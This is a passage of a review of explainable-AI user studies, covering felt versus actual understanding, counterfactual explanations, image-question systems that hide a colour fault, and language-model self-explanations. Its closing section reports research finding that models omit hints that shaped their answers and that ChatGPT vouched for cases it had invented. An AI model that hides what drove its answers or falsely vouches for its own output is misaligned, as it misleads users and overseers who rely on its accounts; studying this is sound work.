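*F* and *U* are the average felt and actual understanding in each group, and $s_F$ and $s_U$ are the standard deviations of the two measures within the groups. Suppose an explanation raises the average rating from 4.0 to 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the average test score from 50% to 56%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Felt understanding has risen by 0.5 standard deviations and actual understanding by 0.3, so *A*, the difference, is 0.2. A negative *A* would mean that people had learned more than they realised.

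Because the formula uses only changes, the scales don't need a common zero. But it assumes that one standard deviation of felt understanding is equivalent to one of actual understanding, and the size of a standard deviation depends on the quality of the measure. Luck makes real improvements look smaller by spreading out test scores. If half of the variance in scores is luck, an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations on a perfect test will appear as 0.35. An explanation that raised felt and actual understanding both by 0.5 would then seem to amplify the illusion by 0.15. Short tests are especially prone to this error, while careless ratings of felt understanding make the amplification look smaller than it is.

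The gap between rated understanding and test scores is also misleading if the two measure different things. People may rate how well they understand the reasons for one decision and then take a test on the whole model. Their ratings could rise for good reason while their scores stayed the same.

Researchers should calculate a margin of error for *A* itself. A significant rise in ratings without a significant rise in scores doesn't show that ratings rose more, because the two increases may be almost the same size and fall just on either side of the significance threshold. John-Mathews's finding about predicting other applications needs this check, since the rise in ratings was only just significant.

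In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured both felt and actual understanding of a program that recommends restaurants to groups. They showed 271 people how five friends, one of whom had unusual tastes, had rated ten restaurants and which one the program recommended to the group. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the sentence with a bar chart. They rated how well they understood the program and could predict its recommendations. They also answered two questions on each of three tasks: predicting recommendations, changing them, and judging whether they were correct.

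The explanations did not significantly raise either felt or actual understanding, so the experiment provides no evidence that they amplify the illusion. They may have contained too little information. For example, one version of the program chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest, but its explanation was only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. The program's choice rule did affect both kinds of understanding. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest analysing the three tasks separately, because a single score can hide differences between them.

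### What surveys of user studies found

Few experiments could apply the formula at all. By Rong and colleagues' classification, 22 of the 97 studies in their survey measured felt understanding and 25 measured actual understanding, but only nine measured both. The survey also lists the effects of explanations compared with no explanation:

| What the studies measured | Studies with a positive effect | Studies with no clear effect, or a negative one |
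|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Actual understanding | 8 | 7 |

Four studies of actual understanding appear in both columns because the result depended on the explanation, the data or the task. The counts fit the idea that explanations raise felt understanding more reliably than actual understanding, but they are rough because a small study counts as much as a large one. An experiment may also find no effect because its test was too short.

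The studies that measured both felt and actual understanding have mixed results. Wang and Yin found that explanations raised both. Cheng and colleagues found a significant improvement only in actual understanding. Rong and colleagues report that the two measures often give different results or correlate only weakly, and recommend using both.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier reviews which found that studies relied heavily on users' reports of satisfaction, trust and confidence. When a study uses only these measures, an explanation that makes people feel better informed counts as a success even if it teaches them nothing.

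*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a more encouraging meta-analysis, in which explanations improved users' performance overall, though the benefit seemed to depend on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise. But users can perform better without understanding more, by following a good model's advice more often.

### A scale for perceived predictability

Researchers often measure felt understanding with one or two statements written for the study. Baer and colleagues adapted the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale for their ratings, but they point out that even this scale lacks psychometric validation. Schuff and colleagues therefore developed and tested a scale for one part of felt understanding, how well people feel they can predict a system.

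The questionnaire has six statements, narrowed down from 60 using expert reviews, interviews and ratings from 200 people. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. Some statements ask users whether they have seen enough of the system's responses, and others whether it behaves consistently or whether they can tell what it will do. People who agreed strongly with one statement tended to agree strongly with the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). This shows that the statements measure much the same feeling, but not that the feeling is accurate.

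The 200 people looked at a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Average scores on the scale were 2 points higher for a version with many consistent examples than for one that behaved erratically. The scale can therefore detect real differences in predictability, at least when people have no opinion about the right answer.

Schuff and colleagues then had another 200 people study 20 classifications by the restaurant-review program, predict 20 more and fill in the scale. The average score was 5.39, so most people felt able to predict the program. Their scores had almost no correlation with how many predictions they got right (*r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.48).

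Even so, Schuff and colleagues conclude that the scale predicts correctness. In a statistical model that accounted for trust, other ratings and the time people spent, higher scores on the scale went with more correct predictions, while higher trust went with fewer. These results are compatible with the missing correlation because people who felt able to predict the program also tended to trust it (*r* = 0.56), so the two effects could offset each other. Trust may have led people to expect correct classifications, and so to predict incorrectly on the half of the test where the program was wrong. The scale may therefore contain some information about actual understanding, but its scores alone aren't enough to identify who can predict the program.

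Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heatmap, while others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. Among those who did not try out their own sentences, heatmaps raised scores on the scale by about 0.3 points compared with bar charts. The format made no significant difference to correctness. This resembles amplification, except that the heatmap is compared with a bar chart rather than with no explanation. However, the analysis held trust and other ratings constant, and the format may have changed those too, so the result is not a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups.

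Adding randomness to the program had the opposite effect. People made fewer correct predictions, but how predictable they found the program did not change significantly. Some of the decline was unavoidable, since even someone who understands the program well can't foresee a random output. But people could have noticed that the program had become less predictable, as they did with the shapes. Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who could easily judge the reviews themselves mistook this for knowing how the program judged them, but they did not test this explanation. People may also have had too little chance to notice the randomness, because only a few of the example sentences appeared more than once.

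## Explanations that leave users unaware of what a model cannot do

To rely on a model sensibly, users need to know what it can't do as well as what it usually does. Developers hope explanations will reveal these limits. In 2024, *The Illusion of Competence* tested whether they do, using systems that answer questions about images and justify each answer in a sentence.

### Hiding colour from the system

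The researchers took systems trained on colour images and gave them some of the test images in greyscale, as a broken camera might. Participants saw every image in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour image and wrongly with the greyscale one, so they could attribute each error to the missing colour.

Half of the 128 items used photographs, and half used computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One question asked what season a photograph showed. A system correctly answered summer when given the colour version, and mentioned the green grass. When given the greyscale version, in which it could not see any green, it answered fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

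Eighty people saw the images, questions and answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. For each of 32 items, they decided whether the answer was correct, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene and was competent overall. If the explanations had exposed the fault, the people who read them should have rated colour recognition no higher than the other group did, and clearly below the other abilities.

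For the greyscale items, the average ratings across systems and image sets were:

| What participants rated | Answers only | Answers with explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | +0.46 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | +0.59 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | +0.64 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | +0.48 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | +0.34 |

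The explanations raised every rating, including the one for colours. That increase was unjustified, because the system could not detect colours. Some of the other increases may have been justified, because the system could still recognise a cylinder, and an explanation that mentioned the cylinder was evidence that it had.

Both groups rated colour recognition below the other three abilities, by an average of 0.26 points without explanations and 0.37 with them. The explanations may therefore have slightly strengthened people's suspicion that colour was the weak point. However, people could suspect this from the wrong answers alone, and the explanations made them rate colour recognition more leniently overall.

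About 90% of judgements in both groups correctly identified the greyscale answers as wrong, so the explanations did not persuade people that these answers were right. People also noticed that the explanations did not match the images, rating them only 1.8 out of 5 for consistency but 3.4 for fluency. The readable sentences may have made people think somewhat better of the system even when they could see that both the answer and the explanation were wrong.

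When the systems received colour images and answered correctly, explanations barely changed ratings of colour recognition (4.45 without, 4.43 with). Ratings of overall competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29, mostly because of one system with weaker explanations. *The Illusion of Competence* concludes that explanations make a system seem more competent however well it performs, but these averages support that conclusion only for wrong answers. With correct answers, ratings were already high, leaving little room to rise.

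The design also made the fault hard to find. Each participant saw answers from several systems, some with colour and some without, presented as the work of one AI system. The researchers mixed the items so that people would not get used to a pattern, but someone who has just watched the AI identify colours correctly has little reason to conclude that it can't see them. A user might notice the problem after enough answers if the camera were always broken.

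The experiment shows that explanations can make people's beliefs about a system less accurate, even when they recognise its mistakes. Participants rated the system's abilities and not their own understanding, so it's unclear whether the explanations made them feel that they understood the system better.

### Why the explanations hid the fault

The systems had learned to write explanations from examples that often mentioned colours. When an image had no colour, they could still guess the colours from the question or from what is typical, such as green for trees. Of the 64 questions about computer-generated scenes, 59 contained a colour word. One was whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. A system given the greyscale image answered yes and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder".

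Developers could easily miss this too. They often evaluate written explanations with automatic measures of how closely the text resembles a reference explanation. On one such measure, BERTScore, the explanations for greyscale images scored at most 0.02 below those for colour images, with most scores around 0.7. But participants rated the explanations' consistency with the image at 4.3 when the system had colour and 1.8 when it did not.

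These systems are far weaker than current ones. Two of the three used a reduced version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, recognise when missing information matters. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either its poster or a plot summary, and predict what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then gave it both and compared its answer with its prediction.

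In the median case, the extra input changed the answer for 70.1% of films. The models' median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on the film task and each of three others. The film figure includes small changes, such as adding one genre to a list. The instructions told models that they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this reminder for two models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The wording therefore explains part of the gap, but the models still mostly predicted too little change.

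The experiment shows that people can't count on a newer model to warn them when it lacks something important. Because no users took part, it can't show whether newer models' explanations create the same false beliefs.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to help people who can't see the image, such as blind users. Participants read answers and explanations from three models, including GPT-4o, and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers added a score based on whether the details in the explanation appeared in the image and whether the explanation supported the chosen answer better than the alternatives. The score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

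Such a score might not reveal the colour fault, because it compares the explanation with the image rather than with what the system received. The trees in the photograph were green, so that detail would pass the check even though the system had guessed it.

### What explanations state and what they leave out

An accurate explanation can also mislead. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with models that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. They used only simple models whose workings they could inspect, so they knew the explanations were accurate. About half of the 200 participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability.

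Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. A feature-importance chart showed how much the model relied on each feature overall. A decision surface mapped how one patient's prediction would change with two features, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), while the others stayed the same. A counterfactual gave the smallest change that would reverse a patient's prediction. The fourth explanation was the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation.

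For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The first was about information in the explanation. For a feature-importance chart, it might be that glucose was the most important factor for the model. The second was about information the explanation left out, such as whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. Participants couldn't infer this from the chart, because it shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct answer to every statement of the second kind was that it was impossible to infer.

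| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Correct about unspecified information | Rated ease of understanding (1–7), compared with the decision surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | – |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | 0.5 lower |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | 0.9 lower |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% | 2.3 lower |

Xuan and colleagues published an exact score for unspecified information only for counterfactuals. The other three are estimates calculated from their regression results.

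Participants found the decision surface and the feature-importance chart easiest to understand. They did best on questions about what these two explanations stated and worst on questions about what the explanations left out. With three possible answers, guessing would have been right 33% of the time. For every explanation except the counterfactual, participants recognised its limits less often than that.

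Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also more misleading, but their evidence is weaker than the table suggests. On unspecified information, people did significantly better with counterfactuals than with each of the other explanations, but the differences among the other three were small. People found the model itself by far the hardest to understand, yet they recognised its limits only slightly more often than those of the decision surface.

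The answer options may also have produced part of the pattern. A participant confused by a counterfactual might answer "cannot infer" to both statements, which would be wrong for the information it states and right for the information it leaves unspecified. A confusing explanation could therefore score well on unspecified information even if participants understood nothing. Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, which is some evidence against this. But they compared participants with one another, not the four explanations, so confusion about counterfactuals in particular could still matter.

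The more secure result is that people rarely recognised when an explanation left a question open. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four. People who did better on information the explanation stated were no better at recognising what was missing. More educated participants did somewhat better, but a background in science or technology made no significant difference.

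Participants were almost as confident about unspecified information as about stated information, though they were right much less often. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 72 for stated information, where 64% of answers were correct, and 67 for unspecified information, where about 28% were. If we read these ratings as percentages, participants were overconfident by about 8 points on stated information and 39 on unspecified information. For feature importance and for the model itself, people who wrongly gave a definite answer about unspecified information were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't give one.

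Some participants may have answered from general knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and may have assumed that the model had learned this too. The model may well have learned it, but the chart doesn't show that it did. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations increased people's confidence.

### Reading an explanation correctly and extending it too far

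Users can make this error even when an explanation is true and they read it correctly. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 50 points, and one applicant gets 47. He lost 30 points for missed payments and 4 for the size of the loan. The lender might give him a counterfactual explanation that a slightly smaller loan would have been approved. He understands this and could act on it, but he may then conclude that the size of the loan was the main reason for his rejection, when he lost more than seven times as many points for missed payments. The explanation doesn't mention them because a smaller loan was the easier change.

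To correct his mistake, he needs to know that a counterfactual doesn't rank the reasons for a decision. Simpler wording wouldn't help, because he understood the wording, and neither would a more faithful explanation, because everything in this one was true.

The private lenders in the earlier experiment with Shapley values made one version of this error when they generalised from individual applicants to the whole model. But people can also read too much into an explanation of a single case. *Explanation Navigator* reports that seven of nine interview participants mistook the features in a counterfactual for the most important ones in the same applicant's current score. Four people wrongly assumed that a feature with a negative Shapley value must be too low, so increasing it would raise the score.

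Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term from software development, where programmers sometimes need to know details that a simplified interface hides. An explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another. A reader who wants to know only which features lowered a score can ignore how Shapley values work, but one who wants to know what would happen after a change needs to know that the calculation never tested that change.

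### Pairing explanations

In 2025, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* proposed pairing an explanation with a second one that addresses what people are likely to infer wrongly from the first. A feature attribution might show that high cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. He could conclude that lowering his cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show him that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would also change the prediction. The attribution would stop him from thinking that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most.

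The proposal gives four criteria for choosing a pair of explanations. The second should add something new, repeat little of the first, and have enough in common with it for people to connect the two. It may also offer a broader or more detailed view. A counterfactual and a set of decision rules would overlap too much, since both describe which feature values lead to which outcome. A counterfactual and a chart of overall feature importance would have too little in common, because the counterfactual concerns a single person and the chart concerns the whole model.

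The proposal also expresses the new information that explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount that the two explanations share. The highest value doesn't necessarily identify the best pair, because explanations with nothing in common would be hard to connect. The formula is also difficult to apply. The proposal suggests counting features or new concepts to measure information, but how much of an explanation is intelligible depends on who reads it.

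The 2025 proposal did not include a test with users, but the interviews in *Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, provide a small one. The nine participants examined three explanations separately and then side by side. Two of them, a feature attribution and a counterfactual, were the kinds recommended for the heart patient. The third used curves to show how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all the interviewers' questions about the applicant.

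People still often relied on the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant found the Shapley values confusing and ignored them. Another had inferred from the curves which features mattered most, and when the Shapley values seemed to match, took this as confirmation that the curves could be used to rank features. A second explanation can therefore reinforce a mistaken reading of the first if the two happen to suggest the same answer.

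In the online study that followed, Xuan and colleagues assigned 316 people to see either Shapley values or curves. Some saw only the explanation. Others could also question a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question. A third group used a version that also supplied a suitable second explanation. Everyone then took a test about new applicants without the chatbot. They recognised that a question went beyond the explanation in this share of cases:

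| Help before the test | Shapley values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot pointed out limits and added an explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also improved people's answers about what the explanations did show, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds. So people had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which is the main worry about the scores in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

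However, the people who used a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. They were also told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, which is what the test measured. Some of the improvement may come from this extra practice. No group in the online study received a second explanation without a statement of the first one's limits, so the results support the combination more than a second explanation alone.

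The chatbots did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. When people saw Shapley values, pointing out the explanation's limits made them rate it as less detailed, and adding a second explanation reversed this. People may have become more aware of what was missing without finding the explanation harder to understand. The test did not ask them to predict scores for new applicants, so it is unclear whether knowing an explanation's limits also helps people predict the model's scores.

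## Counterfactual explanations and the ability to predict a model

A counterfactual explanation shows how a particular change in the input would change a model's output, which should help people predict the model, but it covers only that one change. Suppose an AI values a house with 120 square metres of living space at €400,000, and the owner is told that it would have valued the house at €350,000 with 100 square metres. The owner still doesn't know what the AI would predict for 90 square metres. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether people learn more from a counterfactual that gives a range of values.

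### One value or a range

The researchers asked 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. The AI was a random forest that used ten features, including living area, garden size and year of construction. Each participant was in one of four randomly assigned groups. For the house above, they might have seen texts like these invented ones:

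| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "The AI predicts €400,000." |
| Feature importance | The prediction, plus "Living area: +€60,000. Year of construction: −€15,000." |
| Single-value counterfactual | The prediction, plus "With 100 m² of living area instead of 120 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000." |
| Interval counterfactual | The prediction, plus "With a living area between 80 and 100 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000 or less." |

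The feature-importance group saw Shapley values. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes to one or more features that would lower the prediction by €50,000. Each interval covered 10% of a feature's full range.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while looking at the AI's prediction and any explanation. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the answers and the explanation. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. More accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a £50 gift card.

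On the first task, people who saw intervals made errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than people who saw no explanation (*p* < 0.05). The improvements with single values (0.12, *p* = 0.079) and feature importance (0.10, *p* = 0.163) were not significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior.

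They also describe the result as better understanding of the model. However, participants estimated house prices with the AI's prediction in front of them. People tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so someone who trusted the AI more and moved her estimate closer to its prediction would usually have done better.

The results of the final task fit this explanation. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, while the other two groups did not. Women made smaller errors than men and chose the AI more often. Röber and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of the model may have increased women's trust, but a greater willingness to follow the AI would produce the same pattern. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all four groups chose the AI more than half the time, and the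 explanations made no significant difference.

Only the second task in the study tested forward simulation, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Intervals therefore helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no clear evidence that they helped people predict the AI.

Röber and colleagues treated choosing the AI as a sign of trust because they consider self-reports unreliable. They did not ask participants how much they trusted or understood the AI, so the study can't show whether participants' sense of understanding rose along with the accuracy of the price estimates, or whether it rose without any improvement in predicting the AI.

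An earlier test of explanations with ranges also leaves their effect on prediction unclear. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), users correctly answered 84.1% of forward-simulation questions and 75% of questions about how to change the model's output. These scores are high, but the test had no comparison group for either type of question.

### Learning to predict a drink-driving app

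Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, provide better evidence that counterfactuals can improve actual understanding. They asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a fictional app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten.

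For each of 40 training cases, participants predicted the app's verdict and then saw the correct answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's verdicts for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

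Across both sets of cases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it amounts to fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. But participants couldn't see an explanation of the current case when they made a prediction, so they must have learned something from earlier explanations.

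Warren and colleagues also measured satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the app. Compared with the control group, the counterfactual group was about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate, 0.4 more trusting and 0.3 more satisfied, though the differences in trust and satisfaction were not significant. Satisfaction is only a rough measure of how well people feel they understand, but these results show no sign that counterfactuals amplified the illusion.

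People who saw counterfactuals were 0.8 standard deviations more satisfied than those who saw causal explanations, but only about 0.3 more accurate, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) found a similar pattern among 177 people, who judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either. A designer who relied on users' preferences would pick counterfactuals and might wrongly assume that they taught people more.

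In a second experiment by Celar and Byrne, 173 people decided what they would do themselves, such as whether to drive. Their decisions agreed with the AI's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. But counterfactual explanations did clearly better on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better on six.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which participants used a simulated app that gave advice on insulin doses. Those who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative reported a better understanding of its decisions than participants without explanations did. Yet they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. These results are what one would expect if explanations amplify the illusion of explanatory depth.

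### Feeding aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) used a game to rule out the influence of prior knowledge. Players chose how much of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a model determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every two rounds, all players saw a summary of their choices. Some also saw counterfactuals showing which choices would have led to a better result.

In the first experiment, with 39 players, a pack's growth depended on three plants. More of one helped, but only with the right amounts of the other two. After 12 rounds, nobody in the control group had more than the minimum of two aliens, while the packs of players given counterfactuals had grown on average. These players also identified more of the plants that mattered (3.0 against 1.9) and more of those that didn't (3.2 against 2.4).

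Players with counterfactuals rated their feedback as more helpful than the control group did (3.7 out of 5 against 1.8), so ratings rose along with knowledge. However, players whose aliens were dying had an obvious reason to call their feedback unhelpful. The control group rated their understanding of the feedback slightly higher (4.1 against 3.7). The study reports this difference as highly significant, but that is probably a mistake, because the difference is only about as large as its standard error.

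*For Better or Worse* (2023) repeated the game with 158 players and a simpler rule involving two plants. Some players saw counterfactuals showing choices that would have led to a better result, some saw choices that would have led to a worse one, and some saw both. Players who saw only better choices outperformed the control group from the fourth round onwards, but those who saw only worse choices did not significantly outperform it.

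Despite the difference in performance, players who saw better choices and the control group, which saw no explanations, rated their feedback almost identically, at 0.76 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Players could copy a suggested diet without working out why it was good, so this result doesn't show the opposite of amplification, where understanding improves but ratings don't. Those who saw better choices were also no better than the control group at identifying which plants mattered (6.6 and 6.7 correct answers out of 10). But the control group's score is probably too high, because the analysis left out "I do not know" answers, which were common in that group.

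### Explanations that people can look at during the test

People can do well on a prediction test by reading the answer off an explanation. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023), 180 people had to say which of three cases a model would be most confident about. Some saw a table of counterfactual examples during the test, some saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and others saw no explanation.

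Both formats helped people predict the model's output and increased their trust in it, whether the model predicted people's incomes or which employees would leave a company. For incomes, graphs led to higher satisfaction and trust than tables, but not to significantly better predictions. Since the explanations stayed in view, we can't tell from the study how much people would have remembered without them.

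Participants' comments suggest why a few examples may not be enough. In one question, the model was more confident that an employee would leave if the employee's daily pay was lower. One participant had to choose between daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, and chose 247 because it was closest to the rate of 400 for an employee in the explanation. The participant had tried to match the example and missed the trend. A graph or a range makes a trend easier to see, though many people who saw graphs were unwilling to extend the trend beyond the values shown.

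The best format also depends on the model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026, *Rules or Weights?*) asked 340 people to predict AI models that classified wines or mushrooms. Participants saw the weights of a simple linear model, a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, while decision trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Participants' predictions were significantly worse when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it. They also found it harder to work out how to change a model's prediction than to predict it.

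### A planned test of counterfactuals and the illusion

A research proposal for the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS) predicts that counterfactuals create a stronger illusion of explanatory depth than feature-importance explanations. Counterfactuals seem simple and intuitive, so people may believe they understand the model even though the explanation doesn't accurately reflect how it works. The proposal also predicts that this illusion will lead to worse decisions, but less so among experts, who already know which features and outcomes matter.

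The abstract describes a planned laboratory experiment and reports no results. Each participant would see one of the two kinds of explanation, and the researchers would measure the gap between how well participants think they understand and how well they actually do. The abstract doesn't mention a group that sees no explanation, which the experiment would need in order to test whether explanations amplify the illusion.

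Existing evidence neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between single-value counterfactuals and feature importance, but they did not measure felt understanding. The finding that people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations, without making clearly better predictions, fits the proposal better. However, those causal explanations named only one feature, whereas a feature-importance explanation usually covers several.

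The prediction about experts may hold only when the model matches what they know. Celar and Byrne tested this indirectly by giving some participants the drink-driving app and others a chemical-safety app. The cases followed the same logic, but the second app replaced familiar features such as body weight with technical chemical terms. People predicted the familiar app correctly 66% of the time and the unfamiliar one 56%. They were also more confident about the familiar app and found its explanations more helpful.

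Celar and Byrne then reversed every decision, so that the apps were always wrong. People found explanations less helpful for the familiar app than for the unfamiliar one, and predicted its decisions less accurately. Their knowledge of alcohol made a faulty app harder to predict, but also made them more sceptical of its explanations. An expert might similarly predict a faulty model poorly without overestimating how well they understand it. The participants were ordinary people who knew something about drinking, so the results are only a rough guide to how professionals would respond.

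### When felt and actual understanding rise together

Explanations seem most likely to raise both felt and actual understanding when they are accurate, the model is simple enough to learn, and people can check their predictions. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of participants with fully accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% of those with the least accurate heatmaps, who were also much worse at predicting it. Only accuracy differed between these groups, so it probably affected both kinds of understanding.

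The evidence that counterfactuals work better for simpler models is weaker, because it comes from comparing different experiments. Counterfactuals helped people predict an app that used a five-feature formula and learn which of a few plants mattered to aliens. They did not measurably help people predict a random forest with ten features. Feedback may have helped in the successful experiments, where people saw the correct verdict or the size of their alien pack. But Röber and colleagues also gave people feedback each time they predicted the AI, so feedback alone is not enough.

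Even when average ratings and scores rise together, a person's rating may not show how well they understand the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Even in Baer and colleagues' group with fully accurate heatmaps, ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). Among the 28 people in that group who scored below 80%, the correlations were close to zero, perhaps partly because their scores varied less.

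## Explanations and reasoning traces from language models

A feature attribution or a counterfactual comes from a separate procedure that works on the model. SHAP, for instance, calculates its numbers from the model's own predictions, so the numbers would change if a loan model relied on income instead of missed payments. A language model can explain itself without any such procedure. If a lender asks a chatbot why it rated a loan as risky, the chatbot writes its reply the same way it wrote the rating, by predicting one piece of text after another. It might answer that the applicant has missed payments before. People often give this reason for refusing a loan, so the chatbot could easily write it, and just as fluently, whether or not the missed payments affected the rating.

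### Whether such text explains the model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own output should not count as an explanation of the model. An explanation of the mechanism has to draw on facts about how the output arose, such as the model's training data, weights or internal activity. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again on a longer text that includes its first answer. Sarkar reasons that if the model has no access to those facts, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but the explanation still has no link to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

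In one of Sarkar's examples, New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was and that it appeared in legal databases. The lawyer treated this answer as verification, but it came from the same source as the case and was no more reliable.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model's explanation isn't guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't rule out a correct one. A model that explains its answer processes the original question again with the same weights. Whatever made missed payments count heavily in the rating may also lead the model to mention them in the explanation. The argument is weaker for reasoning traces, because the model writes them before its answer and they can influence it.

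Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a chatbot rates an applicant as risky, cites missed payments, and then rates similar applicants without missed payments as safe. Its explanation was informative, regardless of how the chatbot produced it. Sarkar could accept this and still deny that the explanation describes the mechanism behind the rating. But Sarkar also holds that a model's explanation has no higher standing than anything else it writes, and researchers can use prediction tests to examine that claim.

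Both sides see some use for the text. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked for an explanation should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise recommend treating such explanations as arguments for people to weigh. A doctor, for example, could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses before deciding.

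### What a reasoning trace reveals

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether traces influence answers by inserting text into them. Without inserted text, three models included a particular expected item in over 99% of their answers. Adding a hint against the item to the trace lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points. Traces can therefore influence answers, but they may not mention everything else that does.

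To test for omissions, researchers often slip a hint towards one answer into the question and check whether the model acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that some models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning traces than in their visible answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its traces but none of its answers. Two other models did so in 97.8% of their traces but only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. In these most extreme cases, someone who read only the answers would almost never learn about the hint.

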